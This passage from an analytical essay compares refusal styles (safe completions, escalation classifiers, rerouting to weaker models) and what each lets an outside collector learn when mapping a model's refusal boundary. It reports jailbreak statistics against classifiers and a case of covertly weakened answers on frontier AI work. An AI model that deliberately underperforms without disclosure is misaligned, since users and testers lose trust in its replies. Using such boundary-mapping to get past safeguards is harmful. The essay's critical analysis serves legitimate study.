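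The gain in helpfulness is a little hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over each version's safe replies, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets.

Safe completions make some parts of a harvest harder, because rewording a question should gain the collector less and many replies no longer fit the labels "refused" and "answered". But a safe completion can reveal more than an apology does. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 named the kinds of figures it would not provide, then offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

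Partial answers are also better training material than outright refusals. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a student learned most from harmless answers on subjects close to dangerous ones, where safe completions are most common. A student may copy the teacher's helpfulness without its judgment, as may have happened in the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This helps the user more than a bare apology, but the refusal is just as easy to record.

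### Escalation and rerouting

A system can also hide a preliminary decision. Anthropic's post on Constitutional Classifiers++ describes a first check that uses little compute and monitors Claude's internal activations during every exchange. If this check flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines both sides of the conversation, and the user gets a refusal only if that classifier also finds a problem.

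The older version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system uses about 1% more compute. During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked across many questions.

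Suppose the first check flags 2% of harmless exchanges and the second clears 39 of every 40 of those. The system then refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The 1.95% that were flagged and then cleared get ordinary answers, so a collector has no direct way to learn that they were flagged.

Escalation therefore hides the broad first boundary, but it can make the final one more informative to a collector. The second check helps honest users by removing most of the refusals that fall within the safety margin, and the refusals that remain lie closer to what the developer actually considers dangerous.

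Rerouting reveals much more about the decision, because the service tells users whenever Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Claude Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal also comes with a code that distinguishes it from a refusal by the model itself. Hackett and Garraghan had to infer that difference from outside.

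The service usually also gives a broad category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and a short explanation that identifies the subject but not the rule. The example in the guide says only that the request "could enable cyber harm".

Other features make the record harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. A refusal may therefore have nothing to do with the user's latest question. When developers use automatic rerouting, later requests in the same conversation can also go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. A collector who overlooked this would mistake those requests for ones Fable had refused.

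Charging for refusals does little to stop someone from mapping what a model refuses. When a classifier blocks a request before any reply, Anthropic charges for the request if the classifier covers biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract reasoning, but not if it covers cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused questions of 400 tokens each would cost $40. Rate limits and account bans are bigger obstacles. The charge matters more in a campaign with millions of requests.

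The answer honest users get is not always the one they need. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The rerouting rate reached 100% on one test, ProgramBench.

Developers can combine the two methods. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 checks requests in two stages and sends those it flags as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 does this less often than Fable 5.

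| Style | What it reveals | What a student could learn from it | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | The decision | To refuse in stock phrases | No reason and no way forward |
| Safe completion | Roughly what the model is withholding, and often why | General knowledge of the subject, and a cautious style that it may copy badly | Missing details |
| Escalation to a second classifier | The final decision, but not the first check | Ordinary answers to requests that the second check clears | Rare mistaken refusals |
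| Rerouting to a weaker model | The decision, usually the broad subject, and which model answered | The weaker model's answer | A weaker answer, and sometimes a charge for the blocked request |

### Declining without saying so

A provider can keep its reasons for a refusal private without misleading anyone, as long as the user knows the model has declined. Hiding the refusal lets the user believe that a deliberately weakened answer is the model's best attempt. Anthropic briefly hid refusals this way with Fable 5.

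When the model launched on June 9, 2026, it gave weaker help with developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models. According to the original documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They included changing the user's prompt and the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

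*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protests that began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for the kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

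Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Its *System Card* (2026) records in the change log for June 11 that flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, and the company promised that users would see whenever this happened.

The company also explained why it had hidden the safeguards, in a statement quoted in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that outsiders can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. This is the best argument for concealment, and it applies directly to harvesting, since a collector who sees no refusals has nothing to record. The collector might still notice that the model does unusually badly on some tasks, but would need many careful comparisons to find where the weakening begins.

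The same difficulty affects honest users. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% is an average over all traffic, and the affected organizations would have seen a much higher rate. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their replies would have been weaker, and if they sent 1%, about 3% would have been. They would have had reason to doubt every reply, because they could not have known whether a poor answer was due to a question that was too hard, an ordinary mistake by the model, or a safeguard.

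Concealment also deprives the provider of information. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its classifiers block by mistake, and uses the reports to narrow the safeguards. Users can't report a block they don't know about. Outside testers may likewise take a weakened answer as evidence of the model's real ability.

Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might make more mistakes while it refined them. But by September, it listed frontier AI development among the categories where it measured few false positives. In about three months, it had achieved with visible safeguards most of what it had hoped to gain by hiding them.
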